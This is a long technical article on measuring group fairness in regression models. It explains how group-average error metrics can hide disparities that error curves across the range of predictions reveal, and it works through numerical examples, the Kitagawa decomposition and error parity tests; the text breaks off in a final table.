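# Prediction error by group across the range of predictions: how regression averages hide disparities

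## Regression errors, protected groups and the numbers usually reported

A regression model predicts a quantity from other facts about a person, such as next year's medical spending from age and diagnoses, or first-year college grades from an application file. Insurers, lenders, employers and courts use such predictions, which are nearly always off by some amount. Research on fairness in regression examines whether these errors differ between protected groups, which are groups of people who share a characteristic, such as race or sex, for which unequal treatment is a legal or moral concern. Most of that research summarizes each group's errors in one number and compares the numbers. These numbers can be similar even when the errors differ between groups among, for example, the people with the highest predicted incomes. Plotting each group's error as a curve across the range of predictions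 shows such differences.

### Predictions, outcomes and errors

Let f be the model's prediction, Y the recorded outcome, G the person's group, and v a particular value of the prediction, such as $40,000. The error is f − Y, which is positive for an overprediction and negative for an underprediction. Many statistics textbooks define the error as Y − f, so figures from other sources may have the opposite sign.

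Zink and Rose (2019), in *Fair Regression for Health Care Spending*, also subtract actual spending from predicted spending, so a negative error means that an insurer is underpaid. They studied risk adjustment, the formulas that set payments to US health insurers according to how sick their enrollees are. Suppose people with mental health or substance use disorders cost $10,000 a year on average and the formula predicts $8,000. The average error is −$2,000, and the insurer is underpaid by that amount per person. Insurers that lose money on a group have a motive to avoid enrolling its members, and Zink and Rose cite evidence that they do this by changing which drugs, services and providers a plan covers.

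Risk scores predict a yes-or-no outcome rather than a quantity, such as whether police will rearrest a defendant. If we code yes as 1 and no as 0, we can read the score as a probability and calculate the error as score minus outcome. Individual errors can look large. With a score of 0.3, the error is +0.3 for a person who is not rearrested and −0.7 for a person who is. The average error is still meaningful. If police rearrest 40 of the 100 people who score 0.3, the average error across all 100 is 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, so the model understates their risk by ten percentage points.

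This only works if the score is a probability. *Fair Regression* (Agarwal, Dudík and Wu, 2019) gives the example of a system that screens job applicants, with past hiring decisions as the 0-or-1 outcome. The system's raw score runs from 0 to 1, but a logistic function still has to convert it into a probability, so subtracting the outcome from the raw score would give a number with no clear meaning.

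### Averaging the errors

Here are five people, with incomes in thousands of dollars.

| Person | Prediction f | Outcome Y | Error f − Y | Absolute error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 28 | +2 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 40 | 44 | −4 | 4 | 16 |
| C | 50 | 49 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 60 | 50 | +10 | 10 | 100 |
| E | 70 | 74 | −4 | 4 | 16 |

The mean error is the average of the error column, 5/5 = 1. The model predicts $1,000 too much on average, because the overpredictions for A, C and D and the underpredictions for B and E largely cancel out. The mean absolute error averages the errors without their signs, giving 21/5 = 4.2, a typical miss of $4,200. The root mean squared error squares each error, averages the squares (137/5 = 27.4) and takes the square root, about 5.2. Squaring gives large misses extra weight, so person D's error makes up almost three quarters of the squared total,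 compared with a little under half of the absolute total.

Each of these, computed over one group's members, is an aggregate error, and the difference between two groups' values is a fairness gap. Often nobody calculates either. The standard figure for a regression is R², which compares the model's squared errors with those from predicting the overall average for everybody. For the five people above it is 0.87, which looks good. Zink and Rose point out that risk adjustment formulas are typically evaluated with overall measures like this, and R² doesn't show how well a model predicts for any particular group.

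### Two curves for each group

Now take only the people in group g who have the same prediction v, average their errors, and repeat for every v. The result is the signed error curve:

b_g(v) = E[f − Y | f = v, G = g]

Here E means "the average of", and the vertical bar means "among people for whom". Since f equals v for everyone in this average, b_g(v) is just v minus the group's average outcome at that prediction. The squared error curve has the same form:

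s_g(v) = E[(f − Y)² | f = v, G = g]

A short piece of algebra ties the two together. Write m for the average outcome among members of g with prediction v, so that b_g(v) = v − m. Each person's error splits into two parts:

v − Y = (v − m) + (m − Y)

Squaring gives (v − m)² + 2(v − m)(m − Y) + (m − Y)². Now average over these people. The first term is the same for all of them and equals b_g(v)². The middle term vanishes, because Y averages m. The last term averages to the variance of the outcomes. So

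s_g(v) = Var(Y | f = v, G = g) + b_g(v)²

Squared error is scatter plus squared bias at every level of prediction. Suppose two groups both have a squared error of 225 at a predicted income of 50 (again in thousands of dollars). In the first group, the average income is 50 and the standard deviation is 15, so all the error is scatter. In the second, the average income is 38 and the standard deviation is 9, so scatter contributes 81 and bias contributes 144. The squared-error curves meet at this point even though the model overpredicts the second group's income by 12 on average. Subtracting 12 from that group's prediction removes the bias, but the scatter in either group remains until the model has some way to tell apart people with the same prediction.

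This is a good reason to look at both curves. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) also compares groups on expected residual and squared error, and relates the squared error to the variance in the data.

For a yes-or-no outcome the variance is m(1 − m), so at a given score m determines both the variance and the bias. In the rearrest example, the variance is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 and the squared bias is 0.01, so a large understatement of risk, ten points, accounts for only a twenty-fifth of the squared error. At a score of 0.5, every error is +0.5 or −0.5, so the squared error is 0.25 whatever the rearrest rate. For risk scores, then, the signed curve contains all the information, which the squared curve can hide.

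### One number for each group

The oldest fairness measure made for regression requires the groups to have equal mean errors. Calders, Karim and colleagues (2013) introduced it when they fitted linear models under constraints on either the groups' mean predictions or their mean residuals. Zink and Rose use the residual version as the "mean residual difference", which is the group's mean error minus the mean error among everyone else. They also use net compensation, a measure from health economics, which is the group's mean error alone. The two measures can differ. In the earlier example of a $2,000 shortfall, suppose the group is a fifth of all enrollees, roughly the share of Americans with such a disorder. If the formula is right on average overall, it must overpredict for everyone else by an average of $500. Net compensation is then −$2,000, and the mean residual difference is −$2,500.

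Both numbers let errors of opposite sign cancel within a group. *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017) makes cancellation an explicit choice between two penalties. Both penalties pair each member of one group with each member of the other and penalize differences between their predictions, most heavily when their outcomes are close. The group penalty adds up the signed differences and squares the total, so pairs that favor one group can offset pairs that favor the other. The individual penalty squares each difference before adding, which prevents this offsetting.

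Equal squared error is a separate requirement. In *Understanding and Mitigating Accuracy Disparity in Regression*, Chi, Tian and colleagues (2021) defined "accuracy parity" as equal mean squared error in two groups and the "error gap" as the absolute difference. They argue that training for low overall error inevitably produces a gap when the groups' outcomes are distributed differently. That seems too strong, because their theorem puts only an upper limit on the gap. It can show that a gap must be small, but not that it must be large. The identity above also implies that if incomes vary more in one group among people with the same model inputs, even the best possible model has a larger squared error for that group. Closing the gap may then mean making predictions worse for the other group, without helping either group.

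Bounded group loss avoids that trap by giving up on equality. A loss is any score for how bad a prediction is, squared error being one, and the requirement is that each group's average loss stay at or below a limit ζ:

E[loss(Y, f) | G = g] ≤ ζ for every group g

Agarwal and colleagues took the idea from earlier work, gave it this form for regression, and developed a method for training models that meet it. With a limit of 30, groups with average losses of 12 and 28 both pass despite the difference of 16 between them. Developers don't have to make predictions worse for the first group so that its loss matches the second's. Agarwal and colleagues also suggest using the limit as a diagnostic: if no model can bring a group's average loss under it, the developers need more data on that group or more informative features. The weak point is that somebody has to choose the limit, ζ.

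Statistical parity, or demographic parity, ignores errors altogether. It asks that the prediction be independent of the group, so that for every threshold z the same share of each group has a prediction of at least z:

P[f ≥ z | G = g] = P[f ≥ z] for every g and z

This criterion does not use the outcome Y. Researchers adopted it from yes-or-no decisions, where it means equal selection rates and resembles a rule in US employment guidelines that any group's selection rate should be at least four fifths of the highest group's. *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective* (2025) cites the criterion's use in classification as early as 2009. The constraint that Calders and colleagues studied is a weak version that compares only mean predictions. Agarwal and colleagues use a strong version, now common in regression, that compares the whole distribution of predictions.

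Xi and Yu (2025) observe in *FairReweighing* that a perfect model fails statistical parity whenever the groups' real outcomes differ. A model that predicts $50,000 for everyone passes. Zink and Rose reject parity for their problem on similar grounds, since people with mental health disorders do cost more, and equal predictions would be unfair to them and to everyone else. Parity may still suit someone who thinks the recorded outcomes are themselves the product of discrimination and doesn't want predictions to follow them. But parity doesn't measure whether a model is more wrong about one group than about another.

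### No agreed standard

After more than a decade of work, the field has not settled on a measure. Xi and Yu note the lack of consensus and argue for another criterion, separation, which requires that predictions not depend on group among people with the same actual outcome. *FairMT* (Hu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) also reports no consensus and lists four measures in use. The first compares the groups' distributions of predictions. The second does roughly the same separately for people with high and low outcomes. The third is "error parity", meaning similar average absolute errors across groups. The fourth sorts predictions into bins and applies error rates from classification.

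Hu and colleagues add a fifth measure, which penalizes a model only for the groups that do worse than the best-served one. They argue that reducing differences in error also improves the other measures. This doesn't hold in general, because a perfect model has no difference in error but still fails the comparison of distributions when the groups' outcomes differ.

Papers from 2026 continue to add measures. Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026), in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*, find exact parity too restrictive and let the groups' predictions differ up to a tolerance. The tolerance can apply to the average difference between people at the same rank in their groups, the root mean square of those differences, or the largest one. *A Model Ensemble-Based Post-Processing Framework for Fairness-Aware Prediction* (2026) adds up disparities in predictions over all thresholds. *Maximin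 Relative Improvement* (2026) measures how far the model has moved each group from a baseline towards the best result achievable for that group, and tries to raise the lowest value. *Efficient and Interpretable Transformer for Counterfactual Fairness* (2026) presents a difference in mean predictions, a gap in root mean squared error and a gap in mean absolute error. Which of two models is fairer can easily depend on which of these three measures is used.

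Even if researchers agreed on a measure, they would still have to combine the gaps when there are more than two groups. *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease* (Nakamoto, Chen and colleagues, 2025) finds no consensus on how to do this. It compares an average weighted by group size, an average that counts every group equally, and the largest gap. If a small group has the largest gap, that gap has little effect on the size-weighted average but alone determines the result when the largest gap is used. Some measures also require an estimate of a density ratio, which is how much likelier a given prediction is in one group than in another. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Sensitivity of Density-Ratio Estimation Based Fairness Measurement* (Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad, 2025) finds that changing the estimation method could change which algorithms looked fairer.

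### Calibration within groups

One well-known criterion does look at each level of prediction separately. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, define calibration within groups for risk scores. Sort people into bins by score. In the bin with score v, a fraction v of the people in each group should turn out to be a yes. For a quantity such as income, "average outcome" takes the place of "fraction":

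E[Y | f = v, G = g] = v for every v and g

That is the same as b_g(v) = 0 for every v and g, which means each group's signed error curve is flat at zero. Kleinberg and colleagues explain that if a score of 0.3 means a 30% risk in one group and 40% in another, a judge or doctor who knows this has an incentive to treat two people with the same score differently because of their group.

In *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018) use "group calibration" to mean that the outcome is independent of the group once the score is fixed. For a yes-or-no outcome, this makes the groups' signed curves coincide, though not necessarily at zero. For example, a score of 0.3 could mean 40% for every group. Liu and colleagues proved that, under reasonable conditions, training without a fairness constraint comes closer to group calibration as the model approaches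 the best achievable accuracy. A calibrated model may therefore simply be a well-trained one, and they advise being satisfied with calibration only where unconstrained machine learning would be acceptable anyway.

Calibration within groups also doesn't limit how widely actual values scatter around a prediction. Among people with a predicted income of $50,000, actual incomes can average $50,000 in each of two groups but have a standard deviation of $5,000 in the first and $15,000 in the second. The mean signed error at that prediction is then zero for both groups, but the mean squared error is nine times as large for the second.

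Calibration must hold across the whole range of predictions, and a group's average error can't show where it fails. The insurer in the earlier example is $2,000 short on the average patient with a mental health disorder. The formula might be $2,000 short at every level of predicted spending, or it might be right for four fifths of the group and $10,000 short for the fifth with the highest predictions. The mean error is −$2,000 in both cases, but in the second the insurer has a much better idea of which patients to avoid. Distinguishing the two cases requires measuring each group's error at different levels of predicted spending.

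## How an average can hide a disparity

When the insurer's payment formula is right for four fifths of the patients with mental health disorders and $10,000 short for the rest, the average error is 0.8 × $0 + 0.2 × (−$10,000) = −$2,000. Each term is an error multiplied by the share of patients who have it, and every group average has this form. Let w_g(v) be the share of group g with prediction v, and let m_g(v) be the height of the group's error curve there, whether the curve shows signed, absolute or squared error. (In the algebra of the previous section m was an average outcome. From here on it is an average error.) The group's aggregate error is then

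M_g = Σ w_g(v) m_g(v)

where the sum runs over all values of v. The weights w_g(v) are the group's composition, meaning how its members are spread over the range of predictions. The root mean squared error isn't itself an average of this kind, but its square is. A single number for a group therefore mixes how wrong the model is at each level with how many of the group's members are at that level.

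### Errors that cancel

Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 people each. The model predicts an income of $20,000 for half of each group and $60,000 for the other half. Every prediction is off by $5,000.

| | Errors at a prediction of $20,000 | Errors at a prediction of $60,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | +$5,000 for 250 people, −$5,000 for 250 | +$5,000 for 250 people, −$5,000 for 250 |
| Group B | +$5,000 for all 500 people | −$5,000 for all 500 people |

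In both groups, the mean error is zero, and the mean absolute error and root mean squared error are both $5,000. Measures based on these numbers therefore show no difference between the groups. For example, *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) defines unfairness in regression as the gap between two groups' mean squared errors, which is zero here. Statistical parity also holds, because the predictions have the same distribution in both groups. So does separation, because everyone who earns $15,000 has a prediction of $20,000 and everyone who earns $65,000 has a prediction of $60,000 in either group, and the other two incomes occur only in A.

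The signed error curves do differ. A's curve is at zero for both predictions, while B's is at +$5,000 for the lower prediction and −$5,000 for the higher one. Everyone in B with a prediction of $20,000 earns $15,000, and everyone with a prediction of $60,000 earns $65,000, so the model's predictions for B are too close to the middle. A lender that set credit limits by predicted income would lend too much to all of B's low earners and too little to all of its high earners. In A, these mistakes would affect half the people at each level, and the lender couldn't tell which half from the prediction and the group.

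The squared error curves for A and B coincide at 25 million. By the identity in the previous section, this error is entirely scatter in A and entirely bias in B. Subtracting $5,000 from B's low predictions and adding $5,000 to its high ones would make every prediction in B exact, but no adjustment of this kind would help A.

Errors can also cancel among people with the same prediction, which is why group A's signed curve is at zero even though nobody in A has an accurate prediction. Zhao and Ng (2026) describe a similar limit of their own measure in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*. The measure compares a person's prediction with the average prediction for similar people. Differences in opposite directions can partly cancel in that average, so the result can be small even when the differences between individuals are large.

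### The same curve and a different average

Now suppose the model's mean absolute error is $4,000 among people with low predictions and $12,000 among people with high predictions, in both groups. Low predictions make up 80% of A and 20% of B. The averages are

A: 0.8 × $4,000 + 0.2 × $12,000 = $5,600

B: 0.2 × $4,000 + 0.8 × $12,000 = $10,400

Members of A and B with the same prediction can expect errors of the same size. The whole $4,800 gap between the groups' average errors comes from a difference in how their predictions are distributed. An audit that reported only the averages would show an error almost twice as large for B, and a reader could easily but wrongly conclude that the model works worse for members of B.

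*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) describes the same problem for yes-or-no decisions and calls it infra-marginality. If a bank rejects everyone above a certain risk of default, the share of a group's good borrowers it rejects depends on how risk is distributed within that group. Two groups will generally have different error rates even if the bank applies the same threshold to both and its risk scores are accurate. This makes it hard to tell from the error rates alone whether the bank discriminates or the groups' risks differ.

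Even the best possible predictions of a yes-or-no outcome don't guarantee equal average performance across groups. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows this for each of several assumptions about how groups differ. In one case, the groups differ only in their inputs, such as age or diagnosis. In another, the same inputs lead to different outcomes in different groups.

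Pfohl and colleagues recommend adding a controlled comparison to the usual group averages. The evaluator reweights the whole population so that a chosen variable has the same distribution as in the group, then subtracts the population's reweighted average from the group's average. When that variable is the prediction, the comparison tests whether people with the same prediction have the same outcomes regardless of group. In the example above, reweighting the population to B's composition gives $10,400, the same as B's actual average, so the difference is zero. They warn that a badly fitted model can also pass this test.

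A composition gap can still be harmful. Members of B have larger errors on average, and the developers may be partly responsible if they collected poor data on people with high incomes. The composition also depends on the model, because w_g(v) is based on predicted rather than actual incomes, so retraining the model can move people from one level to another.

### Worse at every level, better on average

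Composition can also make the group with the worse predictions look better off. Take these mean absolute errors and shares:

| | Low predictions | High predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Error in group A | $4,000 | $12,000 |
| Error in group B | $5,000 | $14,000 |
| Share of group A | 20% | 80% |
| Share of group B | 90% | 10% |

B's error is larger at both levels. But B's average error is 0.9 × $5,000 + 0.1 × $14,000 = $5,900, while A's is 0.2 × $4,000 + 0.8 × $12,000 = $10,400. A regulator who required B's average error to be no larger than A's would approve this model.

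Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (2018) describes it for averages in general, where one population has the higher mean overall but the other has the higher mean at every value of another variable. Here that variable is the prediction.

In the best-known real case, the University of California, Berkeley, accepted 44% of the men and 35% of the women who applied in the fall of 1973, which looked like discrimination against women. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) examines a selection of the departments and finds that most accepted a higher share of women than of men. Men and women had applied to the departments in different proportions.

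In a milder case, an average hides an effect without reversing it. Atif and Giudici (2026) report an example from US mortgage data in *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness*. Babaei and colleagues found that race had little influence on a lending model's output across all applications, but a strong influence among applications for large loans. This result concerns influence on the predictions rather than their error, but averaging hides it in the same way.

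A reversal can happen only if the groups have different compositions. In the example, B's average falls below A's only if more than 40% of B's members have low predictions. If both groups had the same composition w(v), the gap would be Σ w(v)[m_B(v) − m_A(v)], which can't be negative because its terms are positive. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) makes this point about comparing two medical treatments. It treats the weights as an "aggregation rule" and concludes that Simpson's paradox is impossible in a fair comparison, meaning one that applies the same rule to both sides. Randomized trials come close to this because random assignment gives both treatments a similar mix of patients. People aren't randomly assigned to protected groups, so an auditor has to equalize the weights by calculation.

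### Splitting the gap

The calculation divides the gap between two averages into a part due to the curves and a part due to composition:

M_B − M_A = Σ w̄(v)[m_B(v) − m_A(v)] + Σ m̄(v)[w_B(v) − w_A(v)]

The bars denote simple averages over the two groups, so w̄(v) = [w_A(v) + w_B(v)]/2, and m̄(v) is the corresponding average of the errors. Multiplying out the right-hand side cancels the mixed products w_A m_B and w_B m_A and leaves w_B m_B − w_A m_A at each level, which confirms the formula.

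For the reversal example, the average shares are 55% low and 45% high. B's error is $1,000 larger at the low level and $2,000 larger at the high level, so the curves contribute

0.55 × $1,000 + 0.45 × $2,000 = +$1,450

The average errors at the two levels are $4,500 and $13,000. B's share is 70 percentage points larger at the low level and 70 points smaller at the high level, so composition contributes

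0.7 × $4,500 − 0.7 × $13,000 = −$5,950

Together they give the gap of −$4,500. The positive term shows that B has the larger errors once both groups have the same composition.

The size of each term depends on the weights. The curve term is $1,800 when weighted by A's composition and $1,100 when weighted by B's. The figure of $1,450 is halfway between. All three are positive because B's curve is higher everywhere, but if the curves cross, even the sign can depend on the weights. For example, if B's error is $2,000 larger at the low level and $2,000 smaller at the high level, the curve term is +$1,200 with 80% of the weight on the low level and −$1,200 with 20% there.

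The curve term is also an average, so differences can cancel out. In the example with errors of exactly $5,000, both terms of the decomposition are zero for signed error, even though the signed curves are $5,000 apart at each prediction. An auditor who calculates the decomposition still has to look at the curves.

The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published this formula in 1955 to compare death rates. A country with many old people can have a higher overall death rate than a younger country even if its death rate is lower at every age. In 1973 the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder separately published a similar method for wages, using regression. It splits the wage gap between two groups into a part due to differences in characteristics such as education and a part due to differences in how much each group is paid for those characteristics. Oaxaca interpreted the second part as an estimate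 of discrimination.

*Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) reports that neither Oaxaca nor Blinder knew of Kitagawa's work. It shows that their method and hers give identical results when the outcome is yes or no, the characteristics are categories and the regressions are linear. Prediction errors in dollars fall outside Kitagawa's original setting, so strictly the version here is an Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition with Kitagawa's choice of weights. Like her method, it requires only the averages and shares at each level, so an outside auditor can calculate it from a published table without access to anyone's records.

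A positive curve term means that people with the same prediction have larger errors in B than in A. The cause might be discrimination in the data, a missing input or more variable incomes in B, so Oaxaca's interpretation doesn't automatically apply.

#### Versions for machine learning

Machine learning researchers use the same idea to explain why a model performs worse on new data. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) gives the example of a model that predicts whether people are employed. It is right for 70% of people in West Virginia, where the developers trained it, and 61% in Maryland. The two states have different populations, and similar people may also have different chances of having a job in each state.

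Cai and colleagues point out that such a comparison only makes sense for kinds of people found in both states. The same is true of error curves. If nobody in A has a prediction above $150,000, A has no curve there to compare with B's. Cai and colleagues therefore compare the two populations on a "shared distribution", which gives most weight to values that are common in both. If a value has share p in one population and q in the other, its weight is proportional to pq/(p + q).

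In the reversal example, this puts 64.8% of the weight on the low level and 35.2% on the high level. The curves then contribute +$1,352. Moving from A's composition to the shared one contributes −$3,584, and moving from the shared one to B's contributes −$2,268. The total is again −$4,500, and the conclusion about the curves hardly changes.

*A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) goes further and attributes parts of a gap to individual inputs. Its motivating example is a model of hospital readmission that performs poorly for patients with heart failure. If the gap comes from how often a few diagnoses appear, the patients may really differ, in which case retraining could help, or the hospital may record those diagnoses differently, in which case its record-keeping may need to change. The method also provides confidence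 intervals and doesn't require knowing which inputs cause which.

### The error parity test

*Error Parity Fairness* (Gursoy and Kakadiaris, 2022) proposes a fairness criterion for regression that compares whole distributions of errors instead of averages. The criterion, error parity, requires a model's errors to have the same distribution in every protected group. The auditor chooses how to measure error, for example as the difference between prediction and outcome, its absolute value, or a percentage of the outcome.

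The test begins with the Anderson-Darling statistic. For each size of error, it compares the share of a group's errors at or below that size with the share for all groups pooled. It then squares these differences and adds them up, with extra weight on the smallest and largest errors. A large total is evidence that the groups' errors follow different distributions. Gursoy and Kakadiaris prefer this statistic to the better-known Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which is less sensitive to differences among the largest errors.

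If the groups differ, an auditor can use permutation tests to find out how. The auditor shuffles the group labels many times and recalculates the gap between two groups after each shuffle. If the real gap is larger than almost all of the shuffled ones, it is unlikely to be due to chance. Gursoy and Kakadiaris do this for the mean, the variance, the skewness (whether the large errors lie mostly on one side) and the kurtosis (how extreme the outliers are).

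If the Anderson-Darling test finds no significant difference, they declare the model fair. That is too generous, since the test can easily miss a real difference in a small sample. They say the method works well even with small samples because ten people in two equal groups are enough for a significant result. But with ten people, only the most extreme arrangement of the errors would be significant at the 1% level, so nearly every model would pass.

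#### Forecasts of COVID-19 cases

Gursoy and Kakadiaris applied the method to forecasts of weekly new COVID-19 cases in US counties during 2021. They tested four forecasting models and an ensemble that combined forecasts from many teams. They labeled a county "White" if the non-Hispanic White share of its population was above the national figure of just under 60%, and "Non-White" otherwise. This gave 2,494 White counties and 648 Non-White counties. They measured error as a percentage of actual cases and dropped weeks in which a county had fewer than 100 new cases, which left at least 44,000 forecasts per model.

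| Model | Mean error, White counties | Mean error, Non-White counties | Standard deviation, White | Standard deviation, Non-White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia University | −9% | −6% | 40% | 46% |
| Facebook | −30% | −16% | 39% | 46% |
| Johns Hopkins | 0% | +6% | 59% | 112% |
| University of Virginia | 0% | +3% | 55% | 66% |
| Ensemble | −10% | −6% | 33% | 36% |

The Anderson-Darling test was significant at the 1% level for all five models. Mean errors were significantly lower in White counties for every model, which for three of them meant greater underprediction. Errors varied more in Non-White counties, and the difference was significant for every model except Virginia's. Skewness differed significantly between the two groups of counties only for the ensemble. Kurtosis did not differ significantly for any model, even though the Johns Hopkins model's kurtosis was 940 in one group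 and 1,550 in the other.

Gursoy and Kakadiaris consider most of the differences in variability small and possibly unimportant. They note that underprediction could have meant fewer medical resources for White counties but also looser restrictions. A plot of the ensemble's errors suggested that much of its underprediction came from forecasts of zero cases. They present the study as motivation for further work, not as conclusive evidence.

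Dropping weeks with few actual cases pushes the mean error down, because it discards a forecast of 150 when 60 cases occurred but keeps a forecast of 60 when 150 occurred. The effect is probably largest in small counties, where more weeks are near the cutoff. The analysis also doesn't compare White and Non-White counties with the same forecast, so the gaps could come from differences in composition.

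*Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2020) shows that a permutation test, which shuffles the group labels, is exact only for the hypothesis that the groups' whole distributions are equal. If only the means are equal, the test can reject far too often. Suppose 100 people have errors with a standard deviation of $3,000, 900 people have errors with a standard deviation of $1,000, and both means are zero. Shuffling mixes the two groups, so the test underestimates how much the difference in means varies by chance. Its false alarm rate would be about 36% instead of the intended 5%.

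DiCiccio and colleagues recommend dividing the difference by its estimated standard error, in the real data and after every shuffle. This corrects the problem in large samples. In the COVID-19 data too, the smaller set of forecasts has more variable errors. The differences in means would remain statistically significant after the correction if the forecasts were independent, but forecasts for the same county in successive weeks probably aren't.

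#### Why canceling errors pass

The two groups whose errors are all $5,000 in size pass the error parity test. Each has 500 errors of +$5,000 and 500 of −$5,000, so their error distributions are identical and the Anderson-Darling test detects no difference. The permutation tests wouldn't detect one either, because the mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis are the same. A larger sample with the same proportions wouldn't help, because the error parity test compares errors without regard to which prediction each one belongs to.

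The test can also reject a model whose curves coincide. When 80% of group A and 20% of group B have low predictions, B has more large errors than A, so their error distributions differ. With enough data the test will reject the model, even though people with the same prediction have equally large errors in both groups.

Li, Park and Dao Duc (2025), in *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models*, list five common fairness criteria for regression: error parity, statistical parity, equal mean predictions, accuracy parity and bounded group loss. None of them compares people with the same prediction. The paper's new test gave fewer false alarms than permutation tests on synthetic data, but it applies to criteria based on group averages, so a model whose errors cancel out within each group can also pass it.

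Yes-or-no outcomes, such as the recidivism that the US federal prison tool PATTERN predicts, are an exception if the errors keep their signs. An error of +0.3 can only come from a score of 0.3 for a person who didn't reoffend, and an error of −0.7 can only come from a score of 0.3 for a person who did. Each score can therefore be recovered from its error, so two groups with the same distribution of signed errors must have the same signed curve. Error parity is then a very strict requirement, because the groups must also have the same composition.

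Chen and Grant (2026), in *RISE*, present a visualization tool for yes-or-no outcomes that sorts each group's signed errors from lowest to highest and plots them against their rank. They object to single-number measures because these hide where disparities arise. For yes-or-no outcomes, their plot contains the information needed to see this, though the reader has to work out the score from each error. But for the two income groups with errors of $5,000, the plots would be identical.

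Dropping the signs of the errors can hide a disparity again. Atif and Giudici rank the distances between scores and outcomes and test whether their distribution is the same across groups. They also examine the largest errors separately, since an overall figure may conceal a disparity there. Suppose half of each group scores 0.3 and half scores 0.7. In group A, 30% of those who score 0.3 and 70% of those who score 0.7 reoffend, as predicted. In group B, 40% and 80% do. The distance is 0.3 for 70% of the people in each group and 0.7 for the other 30%, so the distributions match even though the model understates B's risk by ten percentage points at both scores.

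### When an average is the right number

One advantage of an average over a curve is stability. Suppose individual absolute errors have a standard deviation of $5,000 and a group has 1,000 members. The standard error of the group's average is about $160. If the members are spread evenly over 20 levels of prediction, each point on the curve averages the errors of 50 people and has a standard error of about $710, so some points will look alarming because of sampling noise alone.

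This trade-off arises in *Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026), which evaluates predictions of death among hospital patients. The paper divides patients by ethnicity, gender and insurance into 30 groups, many of them small, and limits its main comparison to groups with at least 100 patients and at least five deaths. Among all 2,997 White patients, the model identified 74.7% of those who died. In four large subgroups of White patients, the figure ranged from 68.3% to 78.2%. The paper concludes that broad averages are useful estimates for a population but can hide differences within it.

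Averages also let a developer rank 20 candidate models, which error curves don't allow when they cross. A single number is easier to write into a contract or track from year to year, although a change in it may only reflect a change in who applies.

For some questions, the average is what matters. If the insurer has 10,000 patients with mental health disorders and falls short by an average of $2,000 per patient, it loses $20 million, whether the shortfall is spread evenly or comes entirely from the 2,000 patients with the highest predictions. In the reversal example, absolute errors add up to $10.4 million for every 1,000 members of A and $5.9 million for every 1,000 members of B. If harm is proportional to the size of the error, A bears more of it, even though B's predictions are worse at both levels. That assumption often fails for incomes, because an error of $5,000 is a quarter of a predicted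 income of $20,000 but a twelfth of one of $60,000.

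## Choosing the error measure, the horizontal axis and the groups

Before drawing error curves, an auditor has to decide how to measure error, what to plot it against and whom to put in each group. Any of these choices can make a gap between groups appear, disappear or reverse, even though the predictions and outcomes stay the same.

### Matching the measure to the harm

Signed error is usually the first curve to draw because it shows whether predictions are too high or too low, which can determine whom an error helps or hurts. Overestimating a defendant's risk can keep that person in jail. Overestimating a loan applicant's income may get the applicant a larger loan, which helps if they can repay it and hurts if they can't. Absolute error suits cases where overestimates and underestimates are about equally bad, such as predicting body weight to set a drug dose. Squared error makes sense when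 one large miss does more damage than several small ones that add up to the same amount.

Unsigned measures are common in software. Holistic AI's *Regression* describes a toolkit that includes the ratios of two groups' root mean squared errors and of their mean absolute errors. Holistic AI interprets these as showing bias against the group with the larger error. If a model overestimates every income in one group by $10,000 and underestimates every income in the other by $10,000, both ratios equal 1, the ideal value.

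Relative error divides the error by the true value, which suits a tax on property value. If an assessor overvalues two homes by $20,000 each, the owner of a $100,000 home pays 20% too much tax and the owner of a $1 million home pays 2% too much. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) uses percentage error as its main measure of accuracy for this reason. In a simple tax without exemptions, percentage error equals the percentage by which an owner's effective tax rate differs from the legal rate.

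Dividing each error by the outcome can show a bias even when the average error is zero. Suppose an assessor values a set of homes at $200,000, and half sell for $160,000 and half for $240,000. The average error is zero, but the ratios of valuation to price are 1.25 and 0.83, which average 1.04, so the homes look overvalued by 4%. If the prices were $100,000 and $300,000, the average ratio would be 1.33. Two groups can therefore differ in average percentage error just because outcomes vary more in one of them. Dividing by the prediction instead gives b_g(v)/v, which is zero whenever the signed curve is zero.

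Average signed error is the right test only for a model that predicts the mean outcome. A model trained to minimize absolute error predicts the median. Mean income is higher than median income because a few people earn a great deal. If half the people with a predicted income of $50,000 earn less than that and half earn more, but their mean income is $58,000, the signed curve is at −$8,000 even though the model predicted the median correctly. A group with a few very high earners would therefore look badly underpredicted.

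*Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (Gneiting and Resin, 2022) extends the definition of calibration to such cases. The developer specifies which summary of the outcomes the model predicts, such as the mean or a percentile. The model is calibrated if, among people who receive the same prediction, that summary of their outcomes equals the prediction. For a median, the error curve is the share of these people whose outcomes fall below the prediction, minus 0.5. For a 90th percentile, it is the same share minus 0.9. Positive values again mean that the prediction is too high.

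### Squared error and yes-or-no outcomes

For risk scores, squared error can make the group with the worse predictions look better off. Consider everyone with a predicted risk of 0.30 in two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffend | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Mean signed error | 0 | +0.10 |
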